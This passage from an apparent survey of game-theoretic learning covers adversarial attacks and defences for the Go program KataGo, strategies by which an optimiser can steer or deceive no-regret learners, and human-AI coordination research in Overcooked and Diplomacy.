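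An earlier test had a similar result. Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method, approximate best response, and applied it to a private replica of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when the victim used 800 visits. By the formula above, the replica's exploitability was at least 0.8 without search and 0.3 with 800 visits.

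### Practising the positions that went wrong

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack. Over the following months, the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation on the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how effective this kind of defence could be. By then KataGo's developers had added further positions, including some that online players had found. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers against the December 2023 network.

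One attacker built rings again and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other used a new method, called the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position, and by then a group of the attacker's stones that had been all but certain to be captured is safe. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, and giving away the stones would have gained KataGo nothing even if the recapture had been legal.

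In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to the training data. This cut the ring-building attacker's win rate from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift attack's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the computation used to train the victim. It learned to build larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

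People could learn this version too. The web page *Positional adversarial training*, which presents the games, reports that the same Go expert used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

If each round of retraining stops one attacker, enough rounds might stop them all. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. They retrained it against the original attacker, then alternated between training a new attacker and retraining the network against it, for nine rounds. In each defensive round, 18% of the network's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were self-play, which was meant to preserve its ordinary skill.

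The ninth victim beat every attacker it had practised against, usually losing only a few games in a hundred. But a ninth attacker, trained after the defence was complete, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits. The victim had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 that the nine rounds of defense took. Stopping a known attack takes relatively little compute, but a defender who wants to train against new attacks has to find them first, and so needs the compute for both. Tseng and colleagues ran out of computing power after nine rounds, and they think faster ways of generating varied attacks would be the most direct improvement.

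All nine attackers built rings, differing mainly in the size and shape of the small group in the middle. A person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against the others, but the retrained networks apparently learned each shape as a separate threat.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play.

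They estimate the Go program matches top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. According to the page *Vision transformer*, its one loss began in a complicated opening that other Go programs had also misplayed, and it won the rematch after the professional agreed to avoid that opening.

The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, beat this transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause of the weakness, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and blind spots gives a player little reason to explore. They have not tested this directly and leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

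The table collects their results. Compute is the attacker's training cost as a share of the victim's.

| Victim | Attacker | Games won by the attacker, by the victim's visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| December 2023, hand-made positions | Retrained ring attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
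| May 2024, more positions | Larger rings | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Ninth retrained victim | Ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Ninth retrained victim | "Atari" attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Ninth retrained victim | "Stalling" attacker | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

Each attacker's share of its victim's training compute includes the compute used to train the earlier attackers it descended from. For the ninth attacker, the last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, under 4% of the victim's total. The share is high for the transformer's attacker because the transformer took little compute to train. Adapting the old attacker to the transformer still took less compute than training the transformer did. Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14%, and the 10% figure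 uses a later estimate of KataGo's training compute.

### Why the same victim loses 90%, 81% or 42% of its games

Accounts of the nine-round defence quote win rates of both 81% and 42% against its final victim, because they refer to different attackers and different visit counts. The "atari" attacker, named after the Go term for a stone that the opponent could capture on the next move, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The ninth attacker won 42% when the victim used 65,536 visits.

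The 90% figure comes from the introduction of the paper by Tseng and colleagues, which gives no search setting. It appears alongside a compute share of 26% and a picture of the ninth attacker's game, so it must refer to that attacker. Since the ninth attacker won only 59% of games against a victim using 4,096 visits, the 90% was presumably measured against a victim that searched less.

The two attackers show that a trained opponent can give a misleading measure of how exploitable a victim is. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped with the atari attacker, they would have found that the victim lost only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits and seemed to be getting safer. The ninth attacker won 59% of its games against the same victim at the same setting. Both attackers had trained only against victims using at most 512 visits, and it is unclear why one attack carried over to deeper search and the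 other did not. Longer training or a better starting point could explain the difference, but neither explanation fits all the attackers.

A win rate of 42% is below one half, so by the formula above it does not prove that the victim is exploitable, and a copy of the victim would have done better. The result still matters because the attacker plays such poor Go in every other respect. Tseng and colleagues therefore use a second standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if there are moments when an ordinarily skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately have done much better. All of their defended programs fail, since an amateur would capture the group in the middle of the ring.

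They also test how quickly extra search helps a victim overcome an attacker. For comparison, they give each victim increasing amounts of search against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. As the victim's search increases, the strongest attackers still win more often than this copy does, so the victim needs more search to overcome them than to overcome the copy.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games. KataGo's training site lists a large network released that April as the strongest with a reliable rating. *Transformers are here*, a note from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that by August KataGo had released a new transformer-based network design, which gave much stronger analysis at about the same speed.

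This evidence doesn't show whether the new networks are safe from ring attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, and those games are unlikely to reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The change of design is little reassurance by itself, because the earlier transformer was also vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues mention that a hybrid of the two designs handled known ring positions better than a similar convolutional network did, but it was still vulnerable.

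### A defence with a proof

Retraining in rounds is flawed because the attacker stays fixed while the victim learns to beat it. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method in which the attacker keeps learning too, and proves that this method finds a policy close to the most robust possible.

Their attacker may have only partial control. It has taken over another player, perhaps a rival and perhaps a teammate, whose usual policy is $\hat\pi$. At each step the attacker's policy $\pi_a$ chooses the action with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the usual policy does. The attacker wants only to reduce the victim's reward, so the contest is zero-sum whatever the original game was. The most robust policy for the victim solves

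$$\max_{\pi_v}\min_{\pi_a}\;V\big(\pi_v,\,(1-\epsilon)\hat\pi+\epsilon\,\pi_a\big).$$

This is the security strategy when $\epsilon$ is 1 and a best response to the other player's usual behaviour when $\epsilon$ is 0. A victim that can count on some normal behaviour has less need to play safe. In the first table, suppose that the column player usually plays L. If the attacker controls fewer than half of the moves, the victim should always play D, which guarantees it $1-\epsilon$. If the attacker controls more than half, the victim should toss its coin, which guarantees it ½.

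Liu and colleagues also bound the damage that such an attacker can do to a victim who takes no precautions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the victim loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In long games, the bound does not rule out great harm by an attacker with very little control. With $\gamma=0.99$, the victim can earn at most 100 in total, and the bound reaches 100 once the attacker controls one move in 200.

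The training method works on two timescales. In the idealised version, the attacker computes a full best response to the current victim, the victim takes one small step to improve against it, and the attacker then computes a new best response. This takes a lot of computation, so in the practical version both players take single steps, but the attacker's are much larger. This keeps the attacker close to a best response, so the victim cannot specialise against an outdated attacker. If both players learn at the same rate, they may keep adapting to each other indefinitely without settling.

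For the purest form, Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's average exploitability over training comes within $\delta$ of the lowest possible after a number of steps that grows as $1/\delta^2$. (They define exploitability as the victim's worst-case reward with the sign reversed, without subtracting it from the value of the game, which does not change which policy is best.) The practical version needs more steps, but still only polynomially many. The proof has several conditions:

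- the policies must be tables, with a separate probability for each action in each state, which excludes neural networks;
- the starting positions must give reasonable coverage of the states that matter, because the number of steps grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly they do so;
- the guarantee is for a policy drawn at random from the whole course of training, and the last one may be worse;
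- the victim has to know the other player's usual policy and how much control the attacker has.

A table for Go would need around $10^{172}$ rows, so the theorem does not guarantee that KataGo is robust. Even where the theorem's conditions hold, the result is only the most robust policy available, and in a general-sum game that policy may still lose a lot to a strong attacker.

The experiments suggest that the idea is useful beyond the theorem. In Kuhn poker, a game small enough to compute an exact best response, two-timescale training produced less exploitable policies than training both players at the same rate, and computing the full best response each time worked best. In simulated robot sumo, Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished victims. The attackers did worse against victims trained on two timescales than against victims trained by ordinary self-play or two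 other common methods. Victims trained for the wrong amount of attacker control were still much more robust than before. Nobody can compute an exact best response in robot sumo, so the comparison again depends on how good the attackers were.

Tseng and colleagues suggest another defence for Go programs, in which the victim keeps updating while an attacker is still looking for an exploit. The attacker would no longer face a fixed environment, and a trick it had practised for thousands of games could stop working. But it could then also try to influence what the victim learns.

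## Steering an opponent that learns from past play

If a player keeps learning, its opponent can plan ahead by choosing each move partly for its effect on what that player does later. Researchers call the planning player the optimiser and the adapting player the learner.

### What regret measures

Suppose two players repeat a one-shot game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the optimiser plays $a_t$ and the learner plays $b_t$, and $u$ is the learner's reward. The learner's average regret is

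$$\frac1T\left[\max_b\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t)\right],$$

which compares the best single action in hindsight with what the learner actually earned. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected average regret falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the opponent does.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic method fails this test, including the obvious one of playing the action with the highest total reward so far. An adversary that can predict the learner's choice can give that action a reward of 0 and every other action a reward of 1. The learner then gets no reward, while some fixed action would have received a reward of 1 in at least half the rounds. A learner therefore has to randomise. A standard algorithm called exponential weights plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the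 action's past total reward. With $k$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, it can keep its expected average regret over $T$ rounds below $2\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$.

In a zero-sum game this is enough to secure the value of the game. Let $\bar a$ be the mixed strategy that plays each action as often as the optimiser did over the $T$ rounds. The best fixed action in hindsight is a best response to $\bar a$, so on average it earns

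$$\max_b u(\bar a,b)\;\ge\;\min_x\max_b u(x,b)=v,$$

where $v$ is the learner's value. The learner earns at least $v$ minus its regret. In the zero-sum version of the first table, where the victim's value is 0.5, exponential weights would average at least 0.483 over 10,000 rounds. As with regret matching, the optimiser's reasons for its moves play no part in the proof.

In a general-sum game, the same argument guarantees the learner its security level on average. It doesn't limit what the optimiser can earn.

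### Leading a learner to the Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can earn by committing to a strategy if the other player then best-responds to it, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy in every round.

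In the game that illustrated the inception attack, the attacker earns 5 from L against U, loses 10 from L against D, and earns nothing from R. The victim earns 1 at (U, R) and (D, L) and nothing elsewhere. Suppose the attacker is now the optimiser, the victim is the learner, and the optimiser plays L with probability $q$ in every round. U earns the learner $1-q$ and D earns it $q$, so U is the best response while $q$ is below ½, and the optimiser earns $5q$. This approaches 2½ as $q$ approaches ½, so the optimiser's Stackelberg value is 2½, compared with 0 in equilibrium.

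At $q=½$ the learner is indifferent and could play D without any regret, so the optimiser should keep $q$ a little lower. At $q=0.4$, every round of D adds 0.2 to the learner's expected regret. Over a million rounds, exponential weights has total regret of at most about 1,665, so it plays D in at most about 8,300 rounds. Each of those rounds reduces the optimiser's payoff by 6. Over the whole game, the loss averages at most 0.05 per round, so the optimiser averages at least 1.95.

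The general proof follows the same steps. It requires that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, because otherwise the optimiser might be unable to make the intended reply strictly best.

Here the learner earns about 0.6 per round, more than its equilibrium reward of ½, whereas the false report left it with nothing. It acts as if the future will resemble the past, and the optimiser plays so that this holds.

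### Changing course halfway

An optimiser can sometimes earn much more by making that expectation false. Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the optimiser picks the row and its reward is listed first. The 0.1 stands for a small number that shrinks as the game gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

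The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Mid, and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom at most half the time, it gets at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays.

Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the column with the highest total so far, starting with Left and breaking any later tie in favour of Right.

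| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's reward per round | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | −450, 0, 0 |

From round 501 the learner's best reply is Mid, but Mid's record from the first half is so bad that it takes the entire second half to recover. Left's small lead is gone after 50 rounds, so the learner then plays Right, the only column where the optimiser can win anything.

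The optimiser earns 900, or 0.9 per round. The learner gains 50, loses 50 and then earns nothing, for a total of 0. No single column would have earned it more, so its regret is zero.

Randomising does not prevent this. The plan works against any mean-based algorithm, one that almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is far below that of the best action so far. Exponential weights and several other popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

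Finding the best plan for a given game is difficult. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's running totals as the coordinates of a point. Each of the optimiser's actions moves the point in a known direction, and the learner's reply depends on which total is largest. The optimiser needs a path through the regions where the replies give it high payoffs, and Deng and colleagues left open whether the best path is computable. The one-shot problem is much easier. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the Stackelberg value of a two-player game can be computed from its payoff tables in polynomial time.

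### Swap regret

A stronger kind of learning prevents such gains. Swap regret lets the learner, in hindsight, replace each action with a different one wherever it played that action:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(a_t,\pi(b_t))-u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. In the example, the learner's swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds where it played Right.

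Deng and colleagues prove that, against a learner with no swap regret, an optimiser's average payoff can exceed the Stackelberg value only by an amount that vanishes over time. In the rounds where the learner played some action $b$, the optimiser played its own actions in some mixture. If $b$ were not close to a best response to that mixture, the learner would have swap regret. The optimiser's average payoff over those rounds is therefore close to a payoff it could have earned by committing to a strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions.

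Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection in constant-sum games and when the learner has only two actions. In a constant-sum game, the two rewards always add up to the same number and the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, so the earlier argument applies. With two actions, the only replacement rule besides always playing one of them is to exchange them. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the two fixed actions, so it is small if neither fixed action would have gained much. The optimiser in the game with U and D therefore cannot average more than 2½ in the long run.

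An optimiser that mistakes a no-swap-regret learner for a mean-based one can lose heavily. Suppose the learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds and then moves to Right. It evaluates Right only over the rounds in which it plays Right, and in those rounds Mid would have earned more. Hartline points out that it therefore starts to favour Mid at once. The optimiser then gets −2 in most of the remaining rounds, and its total is about −900 instead of about 900. It could have secured 0 by always playing Top.

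Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that a learner needs low swap regret to prevent an optimiser from earning more than the Stackelberg value. If some sequence of rewards gives an algorithm a total swap regret of $R$, there is a game in which an optimiser earns $R/2$ more than the Stackelberg value would give it over the same rounds. They also consider learners with private information, such as a buyer who knows what an item is worth to them. Such a learner can still be exploited even if it has low swap regret for each type of buyer separately, so they define a stronger condition that protects it.

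Known methods can convert any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. A learner can also achieve no swap regret by making calibrated forecasts of the opponent's moves and best-responding to them, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains. If the forecasts are calibrated, the optimiser plays L in about 30% of the rounds where the learner gave L a 30% chance. The learner can thus protect itself without assuming that its opponent is rational. However, if it has a fixed budget for the whole game, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because the learner has to choose between spending and saving without knowing what later rounds will offer.

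The protection can also take a long time to work. In an example from Hartline, the optimiser earns 1 only if it plays Up while the learner plays Left, and against Up, Left earns the learner 0.01 less than its other action. The Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner with an average swap regret of just 0.005 could still play Left against Up in half the rounds, which would earn the optimiser an average of ½ per round.

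### Learners that count past actions

Ahmadi and colleagues treat this kind of steering as deception. An optimiser that plays a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy does not deceive anyone, even though it randomises. Their deception bonus is what the best sequence of actions earns beyond the best such strategy:

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_O(a_t,b_t)\;-\;T\,V,$$

where $u_O$ is the optimiser's reward, $V$ is the Stackelberg value and $b_t$ is the learner's reply to the record so far. The learners they study look only at how often the optimiser has played each action. Most of their examples use the learner that plays whatever has the highest past total.

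In one example, the learner wins 1 from the optimiser if it matches the optimiser's choice of a or b, and loses 1 if it picks the other. It can also play c, which gives the optimiser nothing and the learner a tiny reward. The Stackelberg value is 0. An optimiser who plays b, a, b, a and so on gets this result:

| Round | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | 1 |
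| 2 | a | b | 1 |
| 3 | b | c | 0 |
| 4 | a | b | 1 |
| 5 | b | c | 0 |

The last two rows then repeat, so the optimiser earns about ½ per round. The game is zero-sum except for the tiny reward, so a no-regret learner would be safe. This learner is not one, because always playing c would have saved it ½ per round.

If the learner has a strictly dominant action, it plays that action regardless of past play, and the bonus is zero. In other games the optimiser has to give up reward now to earn more later, so the best reply to the learner's next move can be a poor choice. Setting up a single rewarding round can also take a very long time. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game where the optimiser has five actions and only one outcome gives it any reward, and reaching that outcome takes at least 12,901 rounds.

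Because the order of past actions doesn't matter to these learners, an optimiser with $k$ actions can compute its best plan by working through every possible combination of counts. The number of combinations grows as $T^k$, which is manageable only when $k$ is small. For learners that remember just the last $m$ rounds, Ahmadi and colleagues give faster approximations:

- When $m$ is large, the optimiser can divide the game into blocks of $m$ rounds, use one block to shape the learner's memory and collect its reward in the next. If its rewards are never negative, this earns at least half of the maximum.
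- When $m$ is small and the game is long, it can search for the cycle of actions with the highest average reward and repeat it. The total loss compared with the best plan does not grow with the length of the game.
- If it knows only that the learner uses one of several rules, it can try the best plan for each rule, as a gambler tries different slot machines. This earns at least half of the maximum, minus an amount that grows with the square root of $T$. The method requires an action that pays both players nothing, which the optimiser uses to clear the learner's memory.

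With unlimited memory and many actions, finding the best deception is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, and so is getting within any constant factor of the best reward. These are worst-case results, and simple plans like alternating b and a can still be profitable.

Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games with rewards between −1 and 1, with 500 trials per setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. In both, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In zero-sum games it also grew with the number of actions, perhaps because having more actions makes a very profitable reply to each of the learner's moves more likely. These results depend on the learner being predictable. Against a no-regret learner, the average bonus per round in a zero-sum game would shrink towards zero.

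### Several learners at once

With more than one learner, an optimiser is no longer guaranteed the ordinary Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which the optimiser has only one action, so its reward depends entirely on the first learner's choice of T or B and the second learner's choice of L or R.

| Outcome | Reward of each learner | Optimiser's reward |
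|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 1 | 0 |
| (B, R) | 1 | 0 |
| (T, R) | 0 | 1 |
| (B, L) | 0 | −1 |

The game between the two learners has three Nash equilibria: (T, L), (B, R) and one where each learner plays its two actions with equal probability. The optimiser's average payoff is 0 in each. But the learners can also cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L) forever, which gives the optimiser an average payoff of −⅓. Neither learner has swap regret in this cycle. In the rounds where the first learner plays B, for example, the second plays L half the time and R half the time, so the first would gain nothing by switching to T.

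The learners' shared history has coordinated them, much as the signal does in a correlated equilibrium. D'Andrea proves that the optimiser can still secure nearly the correlated Stackelberg value. This value is the most it can earn by committing to a strategy if the learners then reply with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. In the example, the value is −⅓.

Coordinating through past play can also hurt the learners. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace where sellers' algorithms set prices and the owner tries to profit from the sellers. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time.

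Collina and colleagues design algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers use them. In every round, each seller computes the same Nash equilibrium of a game among the sellers and plays its part. The owner then can do no better in the long run than play a fixed strategy. The sellers need to know each other's rewards, but not what the owner wants. If a seller's rewards differ too much from those expected under the plan, it can conclude that someone has abandoned the plan, and switch to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm.

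Computing an equilibrium in every round is slow, and this is probably unavoidable in general. Collina and colleagues prove that any fast algorithms that gave the sellers both low regret and joint protection could also compute Nash equilibria quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### When the optimiser does not know the learner's rewards

The optimiser's plans so far require it to know the learner's rewards. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that no method of discovering them during play works against every no-regret learner. The proof uses two games that differ only in the learner's rewards. For any method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of the Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. This can happen because low regret restricts the learner's behaviour only loosely,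 so its play need not reveal its rewards.

The optimiser can succeed if it knows more about how the learner updates. Suppose the learner in the game with U and D always shifts towards its better reply to the optimiser's latest mixed strategy. The optimiser can try a value of $q$, watch which way the learner moves, and halve the range that contains the tipping point. Ten steps locate the tipping point to within a thousandth. The optimiser then commits to a strategy slightly on the safe side of it. Zhang and colleagues also show how the optimiser can work out the rewards of a learner with more actions, if it knows the learner's update formula and step sizes.

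A narrow safety margin lets the learner deviate with little loss, while a wide one reduces the optimiser's reward. If the learner's total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the optimiser's total shortfall under the best margin is on the order of $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.03 per round, up to a constant factor.

### Sellers who test the market

Some sellers adjust towards an equilibrium without knowing how customers respond to prices. Each seller repeatedly raises and lowers its price slightly in a regular cycle and measures how its profit changes over the cycle. If profit tends to be higher when the price is higher, the seller raises its average price. When all sellers do this at different frequencies, their prices settle close to a Nash equilibrium.

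*Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) shows how one seller can exploit the method. The deceiver adds a copy of the victim's wave to its own price. Whenever the victim's price goes up, the deceiver's does too, which sends some customers to the victim. The victim attributes the extra profit to its own higher price, so it behaves as if its rivals' products were less appealing than they are and charges too much. All the prices and profits it observes are genuine, so it has no false report to distrust.

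The deceiver keeps adjusting the strength of the copied wave until its profit reaches a chosen target, if that target is attainable. In a simulation with three sellers, Tang and colleagues report that the deceiver's profit rose from 950.7 to its target of 1,200. The gain is probably smaller, because one coefficient in their calculation doesn't match their formula. With the correct coefficient, the deceiver's profit at the honest equilibrium is about 1,071.

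The deceiver has to know the wave's frequency and size to copy it. A victim that kept these secret or changed them often would presumably be harder to deceive.

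## Cooperating with partners who are not rational

Assuming that the other players are rational can do more harm in a team than in a contest, because a partner's mistake hurts both players. This holds even though teammates who share every reward have no reason to exploit each other, whereas an optimiser can profit from a learner whose interests differ from its own.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that when an agent assumes a person is rational, the person's mistakes can help the agent in competition but hurt it in cooperation. In each game, the agent picks a branch and the person then picks an outcome. In the zero-sum game, the agent plans for the worst and expects to earn 3, but it earns 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, the agent picks the branch that contains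 the best outcome, worth 8, and relies on the person to choose it. If the person makes a mistake, both earn 1, the lowest reward in the game.

Suppose the other branch of the shared game guaranteed 3. If the person errs with probability $e$, aiming for the 8 earns $8-7e$ on average, which is more than 3 only when $e$ is below 5/7. An agent that assumes a rational partner sets $e$ to 0, so it aims for the 8 however often the person actually errs.

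Even two rational partners can fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions, like the players who learned opposite ways of choosing different numbers. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that trained together at Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play. No person would immediately understand that convention.

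### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues studied both difficulties in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team a reward of 20. The study used five kitchens, including some where the cooks easily got in each other's way and others where they had to divide the work sensibly.

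The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the records in half. They trained a behaviour-cloning model on one half and used it as the practice partner for a reinforcement learner. They trained a second behaviour-cloning model on the other half and used it to simulate an unfamiliar person at test time.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. The learner that had practised with a clone did much better. The stand-in's clumsiness doesn't explain the whole drop, because a learner trained with the stand-in also scored far more than the self-play agents.

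Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. In three of the five kitchens, the agent that had practised with a clone did better than both the self-play agent and an agent trained in a small population of agents. In the other two kitchens, it did about as well as the better of these agents. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant ($p=0.01$) after the researchers removed 41 games that were incomplete or in which people did nothing or seemed to be testing the agent's limits. With those games included, the advantage just missed significance ($p=0.06$).

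The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually relied on everyone walking in the same direction. They kept colliding with people who walked the other way until the person gave in.

Later work showed that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without any human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. When paired with people, the resulting agents scored significantly higher than agents trained through self-play or with a clone of human players.

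But a varied population of training partners doesn't cover everything people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and spoiled the soups by adding onions. Such a person may be perfectly rational, but the agent is wrong about the person's rewards, just as it would be if the person had lied about them.

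*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners chosen to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. The study also found that people follow several conventions, so imitating one typical person would not be enough. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated players, then adjusts it with a small amount of human data, which combines the two sources of practice partners.

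The original kitchens may also have been too easy. *OvercookedV2* (2025) added layouts where players see only part of the kitchen. In three of these, self-play agents scored between 145 and 164 with their training partners, but averaged between −81 and −12 with agents from separate training runs. Training from a wider range of situations helped in one of the simpler layouts. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged above zero, but no method eliminated the gap, so unfamiliar situations are only part of the difficulty.

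### Seven players and many equilibria

In Diplomacy, the players also have conflicting interests. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and in a drawn game each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The scores always add up to 1, but with seven players this does not guarantee that an equilibrium strategy will do well. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk. They all reveal their orders at once, and one player's unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly.

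*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, a program that learns from self-play without human games. Like Nash-Q, it estimates an equilibrium of the stage game on every turn and uses the resulting values to improve its estimates. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the two programs were equally skilled, the lone copy would average 14.3%.

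| Lone program | Six opponents | Lone program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-initialised learner | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised learner | DORA | 3.2% |

The conventions in a game are those of whichever program is in the majority. Even two runs of DORA that differ only in their random starting points do badly when playing with each other. They have probably settled on different equilibria, as the drivers in Chicken may do. The fourth program started from networks trained on human games, kept its human-like move suggestions throughout training and learned only to evaluate positions. It did very well among human-like players, but still very badly among DORAs.

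### Staying close to human play

If people follow only a few of the possible conventions, a learner can look for good play near those. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, subtract a penalty from each player's reward for departing from an imitation of human play, $\tau_i$:

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)} .$$

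The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. If action $a$ earns $Q(a)$ on average against the other players, the best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi_i(a)\;\propto\;\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The learner starts from the human probabilities and shifts them towards better moves. Suppose people play one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move earns 0.1 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, the learner plays the rarer move 23% of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it plays it more than 99.9% of the time. However small $\lambda$ is, a move to which $\tau_i$ gives no probability stays at zero, so the learner cannot drift to a convention that people never use. (This $\lambda$ works the opposite way from the one that measured the simulated intruders' rationality, since a larger value means less attention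 to reward.)

No single $\lambda$ describes every player, so Bakhtin and colleagues draw each player's $\lambda$ from a range. Their program therefore plans for a mixture of careful and careless opponents, while it plays with a low $\lambda$ itself. This replaces the assumption that everyone is fully rational with a milder one, but that assumption is still common knowledge in the model.

Two versions of the program, Diplodocus, trained by self-play with this penalty and then played in a tournament of 200 games. Every game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two other programs also took part, and each of the four played 50 games.

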